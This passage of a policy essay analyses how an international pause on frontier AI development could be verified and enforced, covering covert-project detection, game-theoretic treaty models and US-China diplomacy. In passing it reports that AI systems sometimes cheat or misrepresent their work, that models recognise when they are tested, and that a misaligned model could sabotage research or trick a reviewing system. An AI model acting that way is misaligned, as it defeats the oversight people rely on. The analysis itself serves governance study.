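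He trusts whistleblowers and spies most to expose covert projects. He suggests copying a US programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects, and which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family, which would matter most to scientists in a country that might punish their relatives. Intelligence agencies could look for chip rentals, unusual hiring and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Nuclear arms treaties already forbid each side from interfering with the other's monitoring by satellites and similar means.

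Declared laboratories produce too much code for human inspectors to read. An AI system could read all of it, along with the experiment logs, and report to inspectors only that a certain file contained a new training method, so the company would keep most of its secrets. However, inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted everything, and that neither its staff nor its own AI had tricked the reviewing system.

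Another method Scher favours relies on a covert group needing more chips. Suppose the group finds a better training technique on a small cluster and wants to use it on a large one that inspectors monitor. The inspectors could compare the code of every permitted run with the techniques known when the pause began. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had continued the research. The check would fail if the group had enough hidden chips to train the model on those instead, but it would still keep the group from using the technique in the world's largest data centres.

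The weaker methods can still provide leads. Inspectors could test models for unexplained improvements, but models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Scher also includes lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. The treaty banning chemical weapons sets a legal precedent for short-notice inspections anywhere in a member state, with no right of refusal, but no state has ever used that power.

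### Whether to publish research or keep it secret

Limits on research would affect many people who don't want to build a superintelligence. A doctoral student who finds a way to train a hospital's model with half the data may also have found a way to do the same for a frontier model. Under some of Scher's proposals, researchers in risky fields would have to register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. Reviewers would have to predict where an idea might lead, which is often impossible. Scher also warns that governments could use these powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute political opponents.

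American law has precedents for keeping research secret. It treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment someone creates it, and lets the government block publication of sensitive patent applications. But computer scientists are used to publishing their work, often with the code, and a general ban on publication would slow safety research along with other AI research.

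Plan A proposes total research transparency, under which the public could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Only weights, customer data and a few other things would stay secret. A METR employee defends the idea in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. When METR examined the risks at AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and for months only a small group of its staff could see or discuss all the answers. If everyone could see the research, outsiders could notice problems nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies' researchers could spot violations.

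Transparency would also make new methods less valuable to the company that found them, because its competitors could copy them at once. The METR employee concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. He or she expects governments to settle for a more limited system of outside auditing.

A critic responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A fears that someone will discover and publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would let only researchers with security clearance see advanced work, and would make it a crime to pass it on. This might slow progress, since OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on the transformer, a design Google published. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the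 risks of AI, but that he would be open to a stricter ban if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

The critic wanted Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of an extremely efficient method, and each could use it without the other noticing. Sharing the secret only between governments would keep the method from criminals and small groups, but it might not protect the agreement between the two countries most able to break it.

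*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares total transparency with partial transparency, protected secrets and a ban on compute-intensive research. The ban rests on the assumption that researchers would discover no new algorithms, leaving nothing to publish or hide. Barnett's study suggests that this is too optimistic. If half of recent innovations needed only a few chips, people would still find new methods under the ban, and governments would still have to decide whether those methods should be published or kept secret.

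### When AI systems do the research

Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, a covert laboratory needs chips but no rare experts. Inspectors then learn much less from interviews, because the people running the laboratory might know little about its discoveries.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, if models reached that level at today's running costs. If that means roughly one researcher per chip, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could run about as many AI researchers as a leading company has human ones. Running them would leave few chips for experiments, so they would be far more useful if small experiments were enough than if every idea needed a test on 10,000 chips.

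Users can do forbidden research with permitted inference. A ministry might use an approved model for ordinary office work, such as speeding up its payroll software, but a company could use the same model to speed up the training of a language model, which is what the pause was meant to stop. Inspectors who monitored the requests might miss this if a user split the work into harmless-looking programming problems.

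AI systems that do research would be easier to supervise than human scientists in one respect, because inspectors can record everything a model writes at a declared site. Many measures of this kind would violate a human scientist's rights. Such recording would help inspectors supervise companies that accept inspection, but it would not help with covert projects, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

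He would prefer governments to prevent models from becoming good enough at AI research. A treaty might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research ability. Such rules would help little if existing models already had that ability when the pause began, because people could keep using them.

### How much research AI does now

AI systems now write most of the code at some leading companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in nearly all of their technical work, according to Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

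These figures come from the companies, and AI can write a large share of the code without doing a large share of the research. A researcher might spend a week deciding what to test, then have an AI write the code in ten minutes. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, so people have to check it. Still, the best systems now finish research tasks that take experts hours or days, while in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take people seconds.

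Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already helps research enough to keep speeding up its own progress. Better models help researchers find better methods, and those methods produce better models, but good ideas become harder to find. They calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model ability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the actual figure at around 9 percent since the launch of coding agents.

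On this rough estimate, which depends on companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their engineers, the feedback is about three-fifths as strong as it would need to be, but it appears to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues also think current gains are below the necessary level but probably getting closer to it.

They then look at what might happen after full automation. Suppose that doubling the total research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of AI methods by $2^r$. If $r$ is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to make the next one come faster. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. At ten times the earlier pace of threefold a year, the hidden container's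 1,000-fold gap would close in less than eight months instead of 6.3 years.

That would require the container's owner to keep up with the rest of the world's research, which a pause is supposed to prevent. Epoch AI's author also thinks such estimates of $r$ are too high, because they include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work. He leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent an explosive acceleration. But automated research would weaken enforcement long before any explosion, because inspectors looking for a large covert team could miss a small one whose output a model had doubled.

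### Rules for automated research

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only older models for AI research, and its best guess is that they should wait nine months after a model finishes training. This delay is much longer than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal, and it would apply to every new model. Under this rule, Anthropic's researchers in August 2026 would have had to work with models finished by the previous November. Those models were probably no better than the ones that did 1 percent of the company's research under light supervision in March.

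The rule has several advantages. Customers would use a new model for months before it helped build its successor, giving outsiders time to find its faults. A misaligned model would also have to wait before it could sabotage research or pass its goals to the next generation. The delay would matter little if progress were slow, so people who doubt that it will soon speed up might accept the rule. If progress became very fast, the nine-month delay would leave the permitted models much less capable than the newest ones.

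To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide which tasks count as AI research. Exemptions for safety work and testing would be as hard to police as the one in Amodei's proposal. Companies also keep training models after their first release, so the law would have to define when a model is finished. Otherwise, a company might add new abilities to an old model and keep its original date.

More fundamentally, the rule would stop restricting anything within the first year of a full pause. If companies stopped finishing new models, every existing one would soon be more than nine months old, and the rule would permit them all. It could slow the approach to a pause, but a pause itself would need a fixed limit on the ability of models used for research, or a ban on using AI for such research. The AI Futures Project mentions both as alternatives.

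It also proposes limits on how companies divide their compute. At least 70 percent would serve outside customers and at least 25 percent would go to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access to company systems as an employee would check the shares. To discourage companies from passing off other research as safety work, they would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. They would therefore pay the full cost of any resulting improvement in AI abilities, while their rivals received it free.

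Some companies would try to get around the restrictions. A laboratory might have an outside firm generate training data with the laboratory's own models, then buy the data. The computing would count as customer service even though it helped to train the next model. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. Staff could still make models more efficient, which would let the company serve the same customers with fewer chips.

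A limit set as a fixed percentage of compute also weakens as companies buy more chips. Suppose a company used half its compute to make models more capable and a new law cut this to 5 percent. If its stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, the overall growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it would take just under two years to regain the amount of compute it had used for that work before the law. Better methods would let it do more with the same amount. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that keeping the share constant also gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is least valuable.

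Governments would need better information to adjust any of these limits. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their methods improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Current reporting laws either cover internal use of AI poorly or don't specify which figures companies must give. Without these figures, a regulator deciding how far to lower a training threshold each year would have to choose between the threefold and sixtyfold estimates.

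## Why rival states might stop together, and for how long

National regulators have no authority over AI laboratories abroad. If the United States paused alone, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up, and if China paused alone, it would fall further behind. Both governments might therefore prefer to stop together, but they would face what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which neither can be sure that the other will keep its promise next year and no court could force it to.

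States often enforce agreements by threatening to retaliate. If one country breaks a trade agreement by raising a tariff, the other can raise one of its own, and the prospect of years of lost trade mostly deters both from cheating. The threat of retaliation works less well if a single act of cheating could permanently decide the contest. A country that secretly built far more capable AI might use it to disable its rival's defences or to stay ahead in all later research, and the rival might never get a chance to retaliate. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be that decisive, but a government that thinks it might be will worry about even a small chance that its rival is cheating.

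### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Gan's model of a pause between two countries puts numbers on this fear. Each country gets 1 unit of value from surviving, and controlling advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one of them gets away with cheating. A catastrophe destroys all of it. The chance of one is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances alone and 40 percent if both race. Developing AI costs a country 0.8 units and pausing costs 0.2. A race is then worth

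$(1 - 0.4) \times (1 + 2) - 0.8 = 1.0$

to each country, and a joint pause is worth $0.9 \times 3 - 0.2 = 2.5$. A country that advances secretly while its rival waits wins all the control and gets 3.2, leaving the rival with 0.6. As in the prisoner's dilemma among AI companies, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Inspections can change that. Suppose they have a 40 percent chance of exposing a cheating country early enough for the other to restart development, so that the two end up in an ordinary race. The table shows the value to each country before it pays for the inspections.

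| Situation | No inspections | 40 percent chance of exposing a cheat in time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A country cheats while its rival pauses | 3.2 | 2.32 |
| A country pauses while its rival cheats | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With inspections, a country does better by complying with a pause if it expects its rival to comply, but it still does better by racing if it expects the rival to cheat. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner goes after a hare.

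Trust can change a government's best choice in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. On the figures in the table, a government should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 57 percent likely to do the same. If inspections had a 48 percent chance of exposing a cheat, 37 percent would be enough. Diplomacy and a record of keeping smaller promises could help, but only once inspections were good enough to remove most of the reward for cheating. Even then, as Gan points out, a race would remain a stable outcome if the two governments distrusted each other.

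Some governments might not want a joint pause. In this example, a pause is worth 1.5 units more than a race, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. A government that thought racing was fairly safe and saw AI development as a source of income might see nothing to gain from the agreement, even with better inspections.

### Inspections that expose too much

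States rarely agree to inspections, which is puzzling if inspections can make a pause worth keeping. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections are difficult to accept because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who confirms that a military base contains no banned missiles also learns its layout, which would be useful in an attack. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states refuse, they argue, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

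An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that their own government gains a large military advantage. For some weapons, no level of access meets both requirements.

After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq had no banned programme to hide, but the obstruction left other countries unconvinced of this and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the construction of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered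 weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

Data centres large enough to see from a satellite are AI's closest equivalent to battleships, because they are hard to hide. An agreement that covered only those sites would require little access for inspectors, but it would leave out small sites and most research. Inspecting these would require access that could also reveal training methods. Sealed rooms and hashed traffic are meant to reduce that risk.

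The problem gets worse as armed forces come to rely on AI. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University, cites the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks. To check what those systems were running, a Chinese inspector would need access to classified American military networks.

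### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Inspectors have to find a breakout before the cheating country gains too much, so the time it takes a country to catch up is central to any agreement. In Gan's main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge the leader already has.

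Diffusion has also caused a diplomatic dispute between the United States and China. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

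A simplified version of the example shows why diffusion matters. Suppose the follower is 100 points behind and gains 16.7 points a month, just enough to stay six months behind a moving leader. Its own research supplies 3.4 of those points. Diffusion supplies the other 13.3, because each month the follower picks up about 13 percent of whatever it still lacks. Then the leader stops. Once the gap has shrunk to 50 points, diffusion supplies only 6.6 points a month, and at 10 points it supplies 1.3. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In general, the time needed is

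$T = \frac{1}{\delta} \ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$

where $G$ is the gap, $a$ is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and $\delta$ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as models improve and compute grows. Diffusion then closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated how much diffusion would reconcile two figures from the AI Futures Project, a typical lead of 4 to 8 months and a catch-up time of 12 months. In the simplified version of the model, diffusion's share would be 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

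A leader could therefore stop on its own for about a year before the follower caught up. In the model, such a pause reduces the global risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, provided that safety research continues. A joint pause of the same length reduces it to 27 percent, but a joint pause can last longer. The risk falls to 7 percent after two years and 2.3 percent after three.

These low figures hold only if the first country to complete the takeoff also ends the danger from the other country's AI, for example by disabling it. If it can't, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79 percent risk, compared with 99 percent in a race. The benefit of pausing together thus depends heavily on what the winner could do afterwards, which the model does not explain.

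### The shrinking response window

During a joint pause, neither country's models improve, so the gap between them stays the same, but compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that doubling research speed takes four times as much compute. A follower that starts cheating after a year would begin with the same models as on the first day of the pause but could do research twice as fast.

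| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Slowest inspections that still deter it (average months to find a cheat) | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The inspections in the table can be slow and still be enough, because a state that cheats risks losing more than it hopes to gain. Complying is worth 2.5, while cheating is worth 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the inspectors expose it in time. If the probability of exposure is $q$, cheating is worth $3.2 - 2.2q$ on average, which falls to 2.5 when $q$ is about 32 percent. Inspectors who would need 31 months on average to find a violation have a 32 percent chance of finding it within 12 months.

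As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. A joint pause is worth 1.5 units more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than that for inspections. The cost reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

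The leader has less time to respond than the follower needs to catch up, because inspectors first have to discover the breakout. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the inspectors notice seven months later, the leader has about seven weeks to respond. If they take ten months to notice, the follower is already ahead, although ten months would have been fast enough if the cheating had started when the pause began.

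Gan then changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and each can check this | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
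| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research | It can't start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer. If it lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, each country has more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for inspections. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement does not collapse at month 31.8. By then, the planned three-year pause would end before a cheating country could catch up, so this part of the model no longer applies.

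Making inspections cheaper is the clearest way to make an agreement last, so work on network taps and memory wipes is more urgent. However, Gan counts only the resources that inspections use, not the secrets they reveal. If each government considered the loss of those secrets as serious as the use of those resources, the total burden would double and the agreement could not start.

### Why near-equal rivals have less time

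A follower that depends on diffusion slows down as it approaches a halted leader, but one that relies on its own research doesn't, and more compute makes it faster. In Gan's model, a country six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by the model's formula it would last only about five months.

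If two countries have equally good models, a country that cheats takes the lead on the first day. No inspection can prevent that, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. The agreement can hold for about a year if a cheating country needs a 12-month lead to do real damage, but it can't begin if a six-month lead is enough.

The last workable month also depends on how the countries expect a race to turn out. If both expect the leader to win 55 percent of the control instead of half, it falls from 18.9 to 10.8, because the follower then has less to gain from the agreement and is more tempted to cheat.

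China had perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute in late 2025, so it looks more like the follower in the main example than like an equal. That could change if China learned to make enough advanced chips itself. A leader can delay its rival by restricting chips, which slows the rival's own research, or by protecting the leader's research, which reduces diffusion. In the model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving diffusion instead lengthens it to 14.9. Better security at American laboratories might therefore help an agreement more than further chip controls, and it would probably offend China less.

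### How much to trust the dates

The dates look more precise than they are. Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the risks and inspection costs are also illustrative. He describes the results as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Claude helped derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and Gan checked the output.

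The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact month. Lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 36 months barely changes the last workable month, from 18.9 to 19.1. The catch-up time shrinks in every version that has any to begin with, because the decline comes from growing compute rather than the countries' preferences.

The model also counts cheating as deterred even when it would probably succeed. At the lowest level of inspection that makes cheating unattractive, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To reduce this to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 units on inspections, more than three times what the whole agreement is worth to it. The agreement is safe only if both governments calculate carefully and their view of the stakes matches the model's assumptions. A leader who was desperate or overrated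 his engineers might cheat anyway.

A more dangerous race can even make an agreement harder to enforce. Suppose inspectors expose a breakout and the leader must decide whether to restart. In the main example, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the threat to restart is believable. But the risk is much higher in the AI Futures scenario behind the model, where a race from the start of the pause would end in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The control the leader could recover would then be worth only $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, while the extra development alone would reduce its payoff by 0.6. The leader would rather let the cheat win, so inspections would not deter a follower who knew this.

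Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes believable after about six months. At these higher risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the model, restarting is the only possible response to cheating, but in practice sanctions, sabotage or military force might give the leader a more believable threat.

Other simplifications make cheating look more rewarding than it might be. The model treats falling behind during the pause as a decisive loss. Yet if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full three years, the leader would still finish the takeoff first, because its research is so much faster. To benefit from cheating, the follower would therefore have to use its temporary lead, for example to attack the leader's data centres. The model also assumes that the two governments choose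 only once. If they had to renew the agreement every few months, each would have more reason to protect its reputation.

### Plan A's five years

Plan A would pause development from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in the main example. Planning a longer pause doesn't help by itself. When Gan doubled the planned length to six years in the version with a slower takeoff, the last workable month stayed the same.

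This comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because the response window shrinks in the model only as a hidden project's compute keeps doubling. Plan A would register new chips as factories made them, so a hidden project could grow only by diverting chips from a supply that inspectors were watching. If the project's compute stayed constant and it found no better methods, it would need a year or more to catch up at any point in the pause.

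The model's follower is already small enough to resemble a hidden project. Its own research is equivalent to what could be done with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. If the leader owned half the world's AI chips, that would be a little under 1 percent of the world total, close to Plan A's median estimate of 0.75 percent for a hidden Chinese project. Keeping the hidden stock from growing may therefore matter more to a five-year pause than finding every chip.

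Plan A's late start is a disadvantage because a country that cheated would begin with AI systems far better at research than those in the model. The two countries in the model stop when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Plan A would stop close to the top of the model's scale, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field and the same compute produces research ten times as fast.

Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier restart. Plan A could fairly easily require faster detection if inspection technology kept improving. An earlier restart would be dangerous if alignment were still unsolved, since the five years are meant for solving it.

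### Limits that slow only one country

Governments may try domestic limits before they can agree on a joint pause. Gan finds that some of these limits could raise global risk if a foreign rival kept racing. One such limit, which the AI Futures Project proposes, requires researchers to use older models. Another slows development whenever the risk in a given month would exceed a set level.

With no rival, the leader's risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 65 percent under the ceiling and to 68 percent under the delay on new models. The results differ when a follower races at full speed.

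| Rule in the leading country | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries' takeoffs run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97 percent | 99 percent |
| Older models for AI research | 87 percent | 97 percent |
| 5 percent of compute for capability research, 25 percent for safety | 41 percent | 86 percent |

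The ceiling and the delay slow progress mostly late in the takeoff, when AI is already very capable and every month is dangerous. The leader then spends more time at that level, and the follower catches up while knowing less about how to keep its own systems safe. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole takeoff, so they slow the leader while its models are still less dangerous. The shares in the last row match those the AI Futures Project proposes for American companies. Most of their advantage comes from the extra safety research. They also leave the leader enough research to stay ahead, whereas it would lose its lead if it used much less than 1 percent of its compute for that research.

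If both takeoffs run to the end, the late limits no longer increase risk, as the last column shows, but they do little good. A government considering such a rule would therefore need to ask whether its own success would protect it from a rival's AI. If it would, slowing the last few months could be a mistake unless the rival had accepted something similar.

### A permitted distance from breakout

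An agreement could also set a minimum for how long it would take to get from the best permitted models to dangerous ones. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was similarly meant to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb by limiting its enriched uranium and centrifuges, so that other countries would have time to react if it cheated.

A proposal written shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping applies this idea to AI. Negotiators would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to AI that could improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. They would aim for an estimate of at least two to three years, so that even if it was too optimistic, the team would probably still need at least one year.

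The author argues that the limit has to be well below the danger level because AI can help develop more capable AI. Having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make it easier to enrich the other half, but a model that is 80 percent of the way to a dangerous level can help with the rest. Permitting a model that is harmless in itself could therefore leave inspectors too little time to catch someone improving it.

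Negotiators could adjust the distance by limiting either models or chips. For example, a pause that permitted GPT-6 but halved the number of chips each organisation could hold might be as safe as one that permitted only the weaker Fable 5. If somebody later published a method that made training much more efficient, the authority in charge could withdraw the most capable permitted model. The rules would then become stricter as cheating became faster, which addresses the weakness Gan identifies.

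It would also be much harder to administer than the Iran deal. Inspectors could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but nobody can measure how many years separate a model from one that can improve itself. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so a margin that looked like three years could turn out to be less than one.

The proposal might also require a rollback. Its author thinks AI could be only one or two years from fully improving itself, and would be inclined to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1. Users would lose models they relied on, and no government could prove that it had deleted every copy. A rollback also couldn't reduce capabilities below those of the best models with public weights, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leading models. The later negotiations begin, the more models states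 would have to delete to get the same safety margin.

The Iran nuclear deal also shows that a safety margin doesn't keep countries in an agreement. The deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which gave the other parties time to respond if Iran cheated. But the United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. An AI agreement would face the same risk at every US presidential election.

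### Where Washington and Beijing stand

By December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to limit AI development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in September. In both, the two sides promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The passages on AI do not mention inspections or limits on training.

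According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he wanted the dialogue with China to prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences. Shared testing methods would help with a pause, since both governments would need to agree on what counts as a more capable model.

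Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the other leaders that AI was almost completely good but that its bad elements needed to be managed carefully. He also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

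The most specific result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved whenever armed forces use AI to make decisions. This would limit one way AI becomes embedded in government, though it is much less than a pause. It would also be hard to check, because a system that recommends a strike to an officer can look much like one that orders the strike itself.

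Chips remain the main dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes disagreements over AI chips and export controls as unresolved, and Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. In Gan's model, such controls give the leader more time to respond to cheating, but to Chinese officials they look like an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that an obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would involve while Washington restricts its access to computing power.

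Chinese officials and state media criticized Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown. He had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger and asked Washington to keep its chip restrictions. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, the Los Angeles Times reports. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. But the head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, so the objection is not to safety measures as such.

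Xi wants more international rules on AI than Trump does, but the cooperation he describes is about sharing AI, not pausing it. He told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He encouraged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing countries strengthen their abilities, and later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Most of the detailed plans for a pause would restrict the release of new open-weight models, so China would have to give up part of its offer to other countries if it joined one.

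The researchers at Fudan University are openly sceptical. Their paper, a response to Anthropic's call for a pause in June, is academic commentary, not government policy. They argue that AI training is harder for inspectors to find than missile silos, because companies can do it covertly in private data centres. They say several new generations of models would appear before anyone signed an agreement, and no agreement could cover all the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. They also think no state is inclined to restrict its own abilities voluntarily when it regards AI as essential to its security.

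Their point about slow negotiations is a strong argument against a late pause. Their point about thousands of developers is weaker, because very few of them have enough chips to train a frontier model, although that would change as methods improved. The researchers also doubt Anthropic's motives. They note that the company called for a pause three days after filing for a stock market listing, and that it reportedly helped the US National Security Agency with offensive hacking. A Chinese official who shared these doubts might see a pause led by American companies as a way for those companies to keep their lead.

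The incident channel is a more modest step, but it could help with any later agreement. If one government found signs of a breakout, it might have only weeks to ask for an explanation and decide whether to believe it. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides had yet to settle the channel's details. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

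## What can be done to a state that breaks the pause

A government that found signs of a breakout could use the new incident channel to ask for an explanation, but it would also need a threat to make if the answer was unsatisfactory. The options run from a diplomatic question to an air strike. Scher and colleagues set out detailed rules for most of them in MIRI's draft treaty. Plan A adds a more unusual threat, destroying the violator's new data centres. The times in the table are rough.

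| Response | When it would slow the violator | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | Only if the violator backs down | A channel and a deadline for answers |
| Restart one's own development | Never; it only limits the violator's lead | Chips, staff and a partly trained model |
| Stop deliveries of chips and equipment | After months or years | Control over the factories |
| Economic sanctions | After months or years | Other countries willing to join |
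| Shut down data centres remotely | At once, if the switch works | Special chips, installed years earlier |
| Sabotage data centres secretly | Within hours or days | Hidden access to the violator's systems |
| Attack data centres | Within hours or days of the decision | Their locations, and forces within reach |

### Questions and inspections

Under MIRI's draft, a government that suspects cheating notifies the accused state and the treaty's Executive Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too many.

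If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can call a challenge inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Officials from another member state may watch the site in the meantime and inspect anyone who leaves. They would have a good chance of stopping a lorry full of chips, but someone inside could still send a model's weights out over a network.

The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The accused state also has to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The procedure would work much better for a suspicious building in a third country than for one in the United States or China.

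A threat to ask questions would be credible because it is so easy to carry out. Questions could also clear up an honest mistake, such as a software fault that looked like hidden training. But they would deter a state determined to cheat only if a harsher response was likely to follow.

### Restarting, embargoes and sanctions

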